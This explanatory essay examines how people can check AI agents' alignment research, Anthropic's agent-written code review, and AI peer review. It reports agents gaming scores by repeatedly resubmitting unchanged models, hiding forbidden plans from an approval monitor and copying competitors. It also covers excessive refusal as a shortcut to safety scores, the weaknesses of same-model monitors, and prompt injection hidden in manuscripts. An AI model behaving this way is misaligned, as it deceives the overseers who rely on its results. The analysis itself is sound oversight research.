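The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on any one benchmark scores zero overall. The rule therefore favours methods that repair the fault in general over methods that do well on one test. A separate check disqualified any method that significantly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

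*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the original version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For every fault, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on this hidden benchmark and tested it in two more ways. It still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it beat the untrained model in almost all of the audits with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI invents awkward situations, talks to the model being tested, and has another AI score the conversation.

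The Petri results are the most convincing because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. But its auditor and judge were both Claude models, like the agents. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared training may make the same mistakes, so a behaviour that one Claude model misses could also be missed by another. The Petri results are therefore not an independent check, although they are much stronger evidence that the methods worked than the earlier experiment's result of 0.97.

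The check on general ability was weak. The small models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each method still passed because the test had only 200 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. A reviewer who read only the ten "pass" verdicts would have missed the pattern across them. If training had no real effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be roughly one in 1,000, about the same as ten coin tosses all landing tails. The ten results are not fully independent, since they share the same questions, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. Chen and colleagues report it openly, and in their later version they claim only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

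### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also compared the agents with people. It collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours), or about 32 agent-hours, since five agents worked at once. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage, and the researchers earned $150.

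On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers could not revise their ideas. They submitted written proposals, which someone else implemented and scored, while the agents saw their scores and could try again, up to about 200 times. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method had the same core idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Anthropic puts the agents' version 20% ahead, and a person with a few days to adjust the human version might well have made up the difference. Anthropic also reports a more striking contrast, in which the agents closed 85% of the deception gap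 and the researchers closed 20%, but this compares the agents' best method from each run with the average human proposal.

The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so luck probably raised it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The hidden benchmark and the audits guard against mistaking luck for a working method, but they don't remove this bias from the agents' margin over the human ideas.

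Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea. The agents began with a wider range of methods, but this advantage disappeared after about 20 attempts.

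The agents relied heavily on human ideas. Every run began with a survey of published research, and for sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. The experiment shows only that one more human idea adds little once agents have surveyed the published research.

The finding is partly encouraging for reviewers, because a person who sets a project's direction knows roughly what to expect and should find the results easier to follow. If human direction neither helps nor noticeably hurts the score, a laboratory could have people set the direction so that they understand the work better. It would have to want that understanding, however, because involving them would not improve the score.

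### Checking more methods than people could rerun

People could not rerun 1,601 methods by hand, and the study did not require them to. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper covering the method, why it was expected to work, the data, the settings, and at least five related works. The system then froze the paper so that the agent could not change its account after seeing the result, which is the same reason scientists preregister their studies.

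One AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Approval applied only to that exact code, so any edited code had to go through the process again. The hidden test data sat in a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. The agents submitted a trained model and received only overall scores, which closed off some of the routes that agents had used in the earlier experiment.

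After the runs, another monitor searched the full records, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating and flagged 39 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten used training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

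The 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that a monitor noticed. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and it worked partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating but says this may not hold for future models. The reviewers' main protection is therefore Claude's current habit of writing down what it is doing, and someone has to keep checking that this habit continues.

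These arrangements replaced human checking where it would have been slowest, and they also produced papers that people could read. At fifteen minutes per paper, reading all 1,601 would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, while the agents could finish the research in two days if all ten runs happened at once. If people read only the ten winning papers, they would review about 0.6% of the total. That may be enough to judge whether the winning methods work, since hidden tests and audits support the same conclusion, but not enough to continue the research. The papers, scores and agents' notes also preserve failed attempts, which human researchers seldom publish, so a successor could look up whether anyone had tried a particular idea.

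Evaluators may not need to read everything the agents produce. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Their methods grew more complex over the run, but among methods from the same stage, the more complex ones scored little better, if at all. In a small follow-up on two faults, methods from the middle of the rankings did almost as well in the Petri audits as the winners. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved the audit score by 6.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the winner improved it by 6.6. Chen and colleagues caution that they audited only four methods for each fault. If the pattern holds, a laboratory could stop its agents much earlier, or pick a simpler method from the middle of the rankings, and lose little safety while leaving evaluators far less to understand.

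Experience elsewhere suggests that these records are hard to interpret. The AI-safety organisation Arcadia Impact describes three similar projects in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run involved four to six Claude agents, lasted around 16 hours and typically produced a couple of hundred submissions full of jargon. In one project, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But questioning the agents partway through revealed that one had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor and that another had submitted more than ten near-identical entries to benefit from random variation in the scores. In another project, the researcher had dismissed an entire run and missed the real research in parts of it. Arcadia Impact suspects that people who already have an idea of how a run went ask their AI tools to look for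 what they expect to find.

The agents' language also became harder to follow as the runs went on. The title of one late submission began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". Chen and colleagues required every paper to be self-contained, which is a sensible response, but they didn't measure how well people understood the papers. Even if a monitor confirms that a paper matches the code, a human reader may not understand either.

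### Whether designing the tests becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. In their own study, a person read about 25 test questions and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, to check that the labels were right and that the test produced the intended behaviour. Ten faults, each with three to five benchmarks and one hidden benchmark, would require 40 to 60 benchmarks, or about 2,000 to 3,000 items to read.

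This is a good trade for the people involved, because the amount they have to check depends on how many faults they want to repair, not on how many methods the agents propose. If alignment research consisted only of tasks like these, people could leave almost all individual methods unreviewed without much harm.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the tests, though. In one trial, the researchers gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. The researchers repeated the trial for jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but on average the improvements did not carry over to the others. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to a general fix. They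 recommend using as many as possible, which gives people more tests to validate.

A test also has to remain valid when agents make many attempts to score well on it. A flaw in a benchmark may not matter when a research team tries three methods, because the team will probably never come across it. An agent making 150 attempts is much more likely to find the flaw, and the attempt that does so then ranks first. Human evaluators may therefore have more work to do on each test as the number of attempts grows, even though they don't have to read every method.

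People can sometimes anticipate the flaw. In two week-long runs, twelve agents tried to repair ten faults at once in much larger open models. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers had set up a check for this in advance. In the run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points on the study's 100-point scale but failed the check, and the best attempt that passed got 22. Excessive refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the check, a much less useful model would have won with about twice the score. The researchers in the earlier experiment were just as expert but had not anticipated any of the shortcuts their agents found, so evaluators can't count on such foresight.

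Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is impressive, and it resembles the most important case, in which an AI helps to align its successor. But the 65% is a Petri score, and the agents were optimising their scores in Petri audits, so it is not independent evidence, as Petri scores had been in the main experiment. Learning how much of the improvement was general would require a new test. The comparison also covers only the ten faults, whereas production training has to deal with many others.

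AI can take over part of the work of making tests. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that automatically generates evaluations for whatever behaviour a researcher specifies. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a full test. In Arcadia Impact's most successful project, the agents tried to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their first attempts got the best possible score, so they devised harder tests and then produced a correct and useful result. A second run went much the same way. This is a counterexample to the idea that only people can design the tests, but METR found that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful.

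The agents in that project had a set target to test for, but choosing the target is harder to delegate. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns about AI into precise questions and judging whether those questions capture the original concerns. In March, Africa thought this unlikely to change within 18 months. Chen and colleagues' list of what could go wrong supports the first part of the argument. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Agents have nothing to optimise until somebody notices such a fault and decides that it matters.

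Time may be as scarce as human judgement. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each needed only half an hour of training and a short test. Some faults may appear only when a model has been working by itself for days, and then only occasionally. Testing a single fix for such a fault could take many long runs, and better test design would shorten this only up to a point. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Reviewers would have fewer results to read, but each would rest on less evidence.

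For faults that people can already measure, test design is probably the main human bottleneck, and a manageable one. People who design a test don't have to check every method, but they do have to decide whether the test measures what they care about. That decision is itself a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to miss agents' mistakes on such tasks.

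## Code review at Anthropic when agents write most of the code

The agents in those experiments produced more methods than anyone could read, and Anthropic's software engineers have the same problem with code. In ordinary code review, a programmer proposes a change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is added to the shared code, or merged. If a merged change causes trouble, programmers can revert it, which puts the code back as it was. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review kept up because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it.

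Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had merged about 2,500 changes a day to its main code repository in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The May figure is an average, but the September figure seems closer to a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduced the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average, which implies that the volume doubled about every six weeks. Part of the rise could come from dividing work into smaller pieces, because the company moved to a new review system over the summer and now counts "change requests" instead of pull requests.

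If reading one change took five minutes, reading 2,500 a day would occupy 26 people full-time, and reading 30,000 would occupy more than 300. The team behind Claude Code, the company's programming tool, no longer reads every change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang 2026, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes what the team does instead. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code, which has its own repository. From June to September, the number of pull requests merged there more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

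### How a change reaches users

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to change how the tool saves a conversation. Claude writes the code, runs the tests and shows the output. A second agent, which starts without the first agent's conversation, then checks the change for mistakes. Claude opens a pull request only after this review.

Every pull request goes through automatic tests, and a failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents also search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks those that survive the vote by severity. A separate review looks for security problems, and an unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge.

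A classifier then estimates how risky the change is and decides whether it needs approval from two people, one or none. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests always need a person's approval, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Anthropic now sells a version of this arrangement. In Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository, and if several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. The system reads the policy from the main copy of the code, so a proposed change can't loosen the rules for its own approval.

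Once the change has its approvals, the tests run again on the latest code. Anthropic's employees try the new feature first, behind a switch the team can turn off, and customers get it in stages. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems and can fix the change or revert it.

People also do less of the follow-up work. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that lets Claude watch a pull request for up to seven days, fixing failed tests and responding to reviewers' comments. Claude can therefore write the code, review it and act on the review.

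This can go wrong unnoticed for a while. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer was spending most of its effort on code that predated the change. The system now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. Engineers who built the company's new source-control system had a related difficulty. Willison quotes them calling AI review effective but "myopic", because they had to stop Claude from complicating the design to meet hypothetical concerns.

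### Why the team stopped counting what people read

Wang and the other engineers call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a particular change and which check, human or automatic, can best catch it. Their goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents (failures serious enough to need a response).

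The team tracks the number of human approvals per pull request, the number of human comments, and how long each change waits for a person. It also tracks the rates of reverts and incidents as a guardrail. If either rises, the team concludes that it has only moved people's time from reading code to fixing the problems it causes.

Human review was probably not a high standard to begin with. By March, Anthropic's code output per engineer had tripled in a year. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes review as a bottleneck and reports customers' complaints that many changes were only skimmed. Mesa's *stop reviewing cold code*, a vendor's blog post, cites Anthropic's internal figures that 16% of pull requests received substantive comments before the company introduced AI reviewers and 54% did afterwards. A comment doesn't necessarily identify a bug, and a careful reader may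 have nothing to say, but the old system did not involve a close reading of every line.

According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or underlying model has to raise its score on these tests. This should make the reviewer good at catching the kinds of fault that have already caused an incident.

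### What a falling revert rate can hide

The revert figures are good evidence that humans reading less of the code did not cause a large increase in visible faults, but weaker evidence that review has improved. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team would be reverting 20% more changes in total.

Smaller changes could produce the same pattern without any improvement. Suppose a team merges 100 changes and reverts four of them. If it had split each change in two, and each fault had landed in only one half, it would have merged 200 and still reverted four. The share reverted would have fallen from 4% to 2% with the same faults. The models writing the code also changed during the period. Willison's chart marks the releases of Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and code from a better model needs less correction.

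A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo it. If the engineers fix the fault with another change or switch the feature off, the revert count may not rise. The incident rate should include some of these cases. Neither number includes faults that nobody has found, and changes merged in late September had been in use for only a few weeks when the team published its results.

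Other companies have had a harder time. Osmani's June essay cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams went from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the median review took more than five times as long, and merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani finds the last figure the hardest to dismiss because nobody had decided to stop reviewing. The Claude Code team stopped deliberately, after building other checks, which may explain why it has fared better, although the Faros data cover many kinds of team and can't isolate the cause.

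Some engineers doubt that the approach will spread. *The Greenfield Privilege* objects that calls to abolish code review come from vendors selling a replacement or from new projects where nobody is teaching anybody, such as an OpenAI team that built a million lines of code with no human review before merging. Anthropic is a vendor, and its account of its own success is also advertising. But the objection about teaching is more serious, because a revert rate cannot measure what engineers learn from review.

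### Nobody knows the whole program

Wang says a second purpose of code review is to build shared understanding of the code across the team. According to Osmani's June essay, engineers used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. If agents do most of the reading, engineers lose that way of learning the system, even if the agents catch every bug.

According to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary on the InfoQ article, quotes the team as adding "we don't think anyone needs to", since Claude can explain whichever part an engineer is working on.

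Before AI, companies managed well enough without any one person understanding all of a large program, but each part had an author who had understood it at some point. An engineer who asks Claude for a feature and approves the result may never have known how it works. The team's rule, "You land it, you own it", makes someone responsible for each change but doesn't ensure that they understand it.

Kent Beck, a programmer who works mostly with AI, writes in *party of one for code review* that he reviews code to see whether it is staying easy to change, a purpose between catching bugs and sharing knowledge. A program can pass all its tests while its structure steadily worsens, and each change may look harmless by itself. A reviewer who reads only the risky changes could easily miss this decline.

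For ordinary maintenance, Claude's explanations may be enough, since an engineer who acts on a wrong explanation will often find out when a test fails. Taking over the code from Claude would be harder, because the engineers would have to work without those explanations. Reverting one bad change can take minutes, but going back to the last version that people understood could mean throwing away months of work.

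### Claude reviewing Claude

paddo objects that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude. If Claude has a blind spot, five votes from Claude will not correct for it.

paddo has some data on this from private projects, where Claude reviews each change and then a model from another company reviews it again. In 51 cases the second model looked at a change that Claude had already reviewed. It found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. In one case, a program would have counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. Another bug let one user read another's files.

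These numbers are rough, as paddo says. Claude reviewed at only medium effort, some code changed between the two reviews, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases. Claude also decided which of the second model's findings were real, and it rejected about a quarter. Any second review may find something the first missed, so a fair test would compare one by a different model with one by Claude.

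In a smaller experiment, paddo had models redo real changes from an existing project and graded them with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Using another company's model is a cheap improvement but not a complete solution, since every model failed on another change.

Anthropic's engineers had asked readers what they had got wrong, and their later posts only partly answer that question. Osmani's November guide explains how to have Claude read another bot's comments and check each one against the code. A team could use this to bring in a rival model. But in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, published the same month, Osmani (2026) still says that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code.

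### Whether alignment research could rely on the same checks

The Claude Code team could read less code because most faults in its product show up quickly and are easy to undo. In the talk *Engineering at AI Speed*, Wolff, a member of the team, stresses the value of using one's own product and rapidly "unshipping" what doesn't work. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends fast tests that give consistent results, because an agent that faces a slow or unreliable test may learn to retry instead of fixing the problem.

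Some alignment research has similar conditions. The agents that repaired known faults in small models got their scores quickly, and a researcher could discard a bad method without consequences. Osmani's warning applies there too, since some agents resubmitted an unchanged model instead of improving it.

Mistakes are much harder to catch in fuzzy tasks that are difficult to supervise. If an agent misreads a set of ambiguous transcripts and concludes that a model is not scheming, no failing test or customer complaint will reveal the mistake. A research programme built on a flawed measure of honesty might never retract a result, so its record would look better than Claude Code's.

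A mistaken finding is also harder to reverse. A team can withdraw it quickly, but by then other agents may have designed experiments around it, and developers may have used it to train a model. Developers can retrain the model at some expense, but they can't recall it if they have published its weights. Trying a model on employees first helps only if it behaves the same way with them as with everyone else, and a scheming model might not.

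Risk-based approval would partly carry over to alignment research. It works well for code because the location of a change is a good guide to its risk, so a rule can cover every change to the billing system, for example. Anthropic similarly reserves human experts for security-sensitive code and legal risk, according to *Running an AI-native engineering org*, but expects the balance to shift as models improve. An alignment team could require a person's approval for any change to the code that scores models, the instructions given to monitors or the hidden test data. These are easy to locate and probably a small part of the total. The rule would not cover an agent's interpretation of a result, which can matter just as much and has no fixed place in the code.

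In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), the software engineer Niko Matsakis proposes a way to handle claims that no program can check. An agent records the inputs and reasons behind each judgement. An automatic check confirms that the inputs are accurate, and if one of them later changes, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. For alignment research, this could identify every conclusion that relied on a measure of honesty that was later revised. The reasons stay unchecked until another agent or a person reads them. But if the agents proved untrustworthy, their successors would at least have a reliable list of the inputs each conclusion used, and could start with the conclusions that depended on the most doubtful ones.

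## Expert and peer review of AI-written research papers

Peer review is science's existing system for checking reasoning that no program can test. Independent experts read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it and tell the editors what is wrong with it. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, which now receive far more papers than they did a year or two ago.

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the organisers nearly tripled the review committee, to over 28,000 people, and sent 22,977 papers to full review, with at least two human reviews each in the first round. At three hours per review, as in Leike's NeurIPS example, that comes to about 138,000 hours,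 or roughly 70 years of full-time work.

A conference can find that much labour because the people who submit papers can also review them. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, counts 75,000 authors across the AAAI-26 submissions. When AI agents write the papers, the number of papers can grow without adding potential reviewers.

People no longer do all of the reviewing either. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that an AI detector classified about 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. According to the newsletter Scalene, submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen by 42%, and nearly 40% of its reviews contain some AI-generated text. Detectors make mistakes, and some reviewers may only have asked AI to polish their prose. Even so,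 the number of human reviews probably overstates how much human scrutiny papers get, because some reviewers may not have examined the paper closely themselves.

### AAAI's trial of AI reviews

AAAI gave every paper in full review one AI review, labelled as such, alongside the human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each.

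Authors and committee members then rated both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, and their largest advantage was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. But they were more likely to overstate minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance badly.

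In a voluntary survey, only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. The survey drew about 2,000 responses about AI reviews. Since several people could have responded for each paper, well under a tenth of those eligible did. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having a language model plant 783 faults in papers that AAAI had accepted the year before, then checking whether the system's reviews pointed them out. The reviews caught 64% of the faults, compared with 43% for reviews produced by a single plain prompt. The system caught 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The stage that specialised in significance had caught 53% of the significance faults, so the final reviews omitted some faults that this stage had found.

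No human reviewers took this test, so nobody knows whether they would have beaten 64%. The test also didn't penalize false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored well. And faults invented by one language model may be easier for another to spot than researchers' own mistakes.

### Whether AI reviews are better than expert ones

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from a comparison with unusually good human reviewers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The collection held 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

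Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions, one with only the human reviewers' instructions and the other with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review ranked higher only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the aspect of the paper.

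In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), three former journal editors compared pairs of AI and human reviews without knowing that AI had written any of them. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, but all three judged the same ten pairs, so the effective sample is smaller than 30. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones, and no invented sources.

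A "better" review here was mainly one that a judge preferred, either overall or in one of seven areas such as methods, framing and figures. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that GPT-5.5 made its overall choice without seeing the paper. When the researchers later gave it the paper as well, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The count of incorrect claims is a more objective measure, but a review whose claims are all correct could still miss an error that invalidates the paper. Measuring how often reviewers miss such errors would require papers with planted or known errors, as in AAAI's test, and human reviewers to look for them.

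Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists other objections. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model produced the criteria for comparing reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. An editor from outside the field could easily prefer the more fluent review. King and Worthington anticipated part of this problem by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, comparing only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead in both tests. Erz uses AI to find problems in drafts before colleagues see them, and readily believes that it is good at this.

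I find the result convincing for that purpose. But the reviewers' task in rapidPeer is to help authors improve their drafts, not to decide whether a paper is sound enough to rely on. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved.

Of two other comparisons from 2026, one favored human reviewers and the other favored AI. According to King and Worthington, human reviewers of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different AI systems and measures, and an editor can prefer a review that makes fewer points, so the results do not necessarily contradict each other.

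*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the cardiology study, compared AI reviews of 40 manuscripts, half of which had been accepted, with 77 human reviews. It treats agreement with the journal's final decision as the measure that ultimately matters. This measure probably favours the human reviewers, because the editors would normally have read their reviews before deciding. Reviewers also score well on it when they agree with a bad decision.

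*CMU Paper Reviewer*, the project page for an AI reviewing tool, describes a more informative method, in which scientists judged every comment separately. By that standard, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The tool itself averaged 4.7 comments per paper with a precision (the share of comments that were good) of 95.5%, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a rival tool, averaged 11.1 with a precision of 59.8%. The CMU tool therefore made about 4.5 good comments and 0.2 bad ones per paper, and the Stanford tool made about 6.6 good and 4.5 bad. An author with time to spare might prefer the longer list, but someone reviewing the work of dozens of agents would probably prefer the shorter one, since every bad comment takes time to dismiss.

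### How AI reviewers can be fooled

*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, *Science News*, July 2026) reports that these tools have serious problems. One known weakness is prompt injection, in which an author can hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a manuscript.

Some AI reviewers approve nearly everything even when nobody tries to trick them. Verma's team asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four recommended accepting nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter. Nobody had told the models how many places there were, and some of the rejected papers may have been sound, but a reviewer that accepts almost everything does little to identify the bad papers.

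AI reviewers can also give the same paper different scores when they evaluate it again. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model gave identical scores across ten repeated evaluations for only 56.5% of papers. Human committees are inconsistent too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that about half of the papers NeurIPS accepted would have been rejected if the process had been run again. The figure comes from the same experiment that Leike cited for its 77% agreement. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers and disagree on 23%, each accepts about 11.5% that the other rejects, which is nearly half of its acceptances.

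Inconsistent reviewing matters more when an AI agent can keep resubmitting a paper. If a worthless paper has a one-in-ten chance of passing an AI review, an agent that revises and resubmits it has about a 65% chance of getting it through at least once in ten independent attempts. Human authors can also resubmit, but they usually have to wait months for each decision.

Human reviewers don't reliably catch what AI reviewers miss. Voss reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found more than 50 invented claims that several human reviewers had overlooked in ICLR 2026 submissions.

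AI reviews can also create more work for people. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous author who had two AI agents reanalyse the work of two prominent economists and a third agent check the results. The author published a list of alleged errors without the data or code behind it, so nobody could check the audit, and one of the economists called its promotion a hit job. A laboratory could avoid this dispute by keeping its records, but it would still have to decide which of the alleged errors were real.

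### Experts judging AI research on their own questions

AI-written papers have already passed blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes how a system called The AI Scientist produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But people had selected the most promising work at each stage, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer could submit many papers and report only the successes. A reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may also fail to determine whether a finding is correct, new and useful.

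Kirgis and colleagues therefore chose graders who knew the question far better than an ordinary reviewer would. They found two research teams whose NeurIPS submissions were not yet public and gave AI agents the central question from each submission. Members of the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that works with tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for experiments.

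The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers. On a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance, the personas paper got 2 and the other got 1. In the personas paper, the agent tested a handful of traits that looked hand-picked, using a measure that might have been circular. In the other, the agent tried a few ways of detecting the change, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "proof by example" fallacy.

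The graders found these faults by reading the papers. Kirgis and colleagues do not report how many hours this took, but they say that such grading requires an expert on the question and "days on the review", which is why they studied only two papers. A rewrite also helped the reviewers. The organisers had asked for it because the agents' first versions were so hard to read, and even then one reviewer complained that the hedging obscured what the agent had done.

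A reviewer could have found many of the same faults from the finished paper alone. The agents had access to an AI reviewer that saw nothing else, and it objected to the hand-picked traits, the doubtful measure and the general conclusion drawn from a few failures. But it listed these alongside many minor complaints, and it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts thought were clear rejections. AAAI's respondents had also complained about this failure to separate serious faults from minor ones.

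The agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have redesigned the research. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that this tool's scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers agree with each other. Human reviewers often disagree, so this level of agreement is a low standard for deciding whether to trust a paper.

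Inside knowledge helped more in judging the ideas the agents had abandoned. The original authors recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own early ones, so they could tell that the agents had started sensibly. An outsider would have found it harder to judge whether those ideas deserved another week. Readers also could not have learned from the paper alone how little effort went into them. The organisers learned from the logs that the personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

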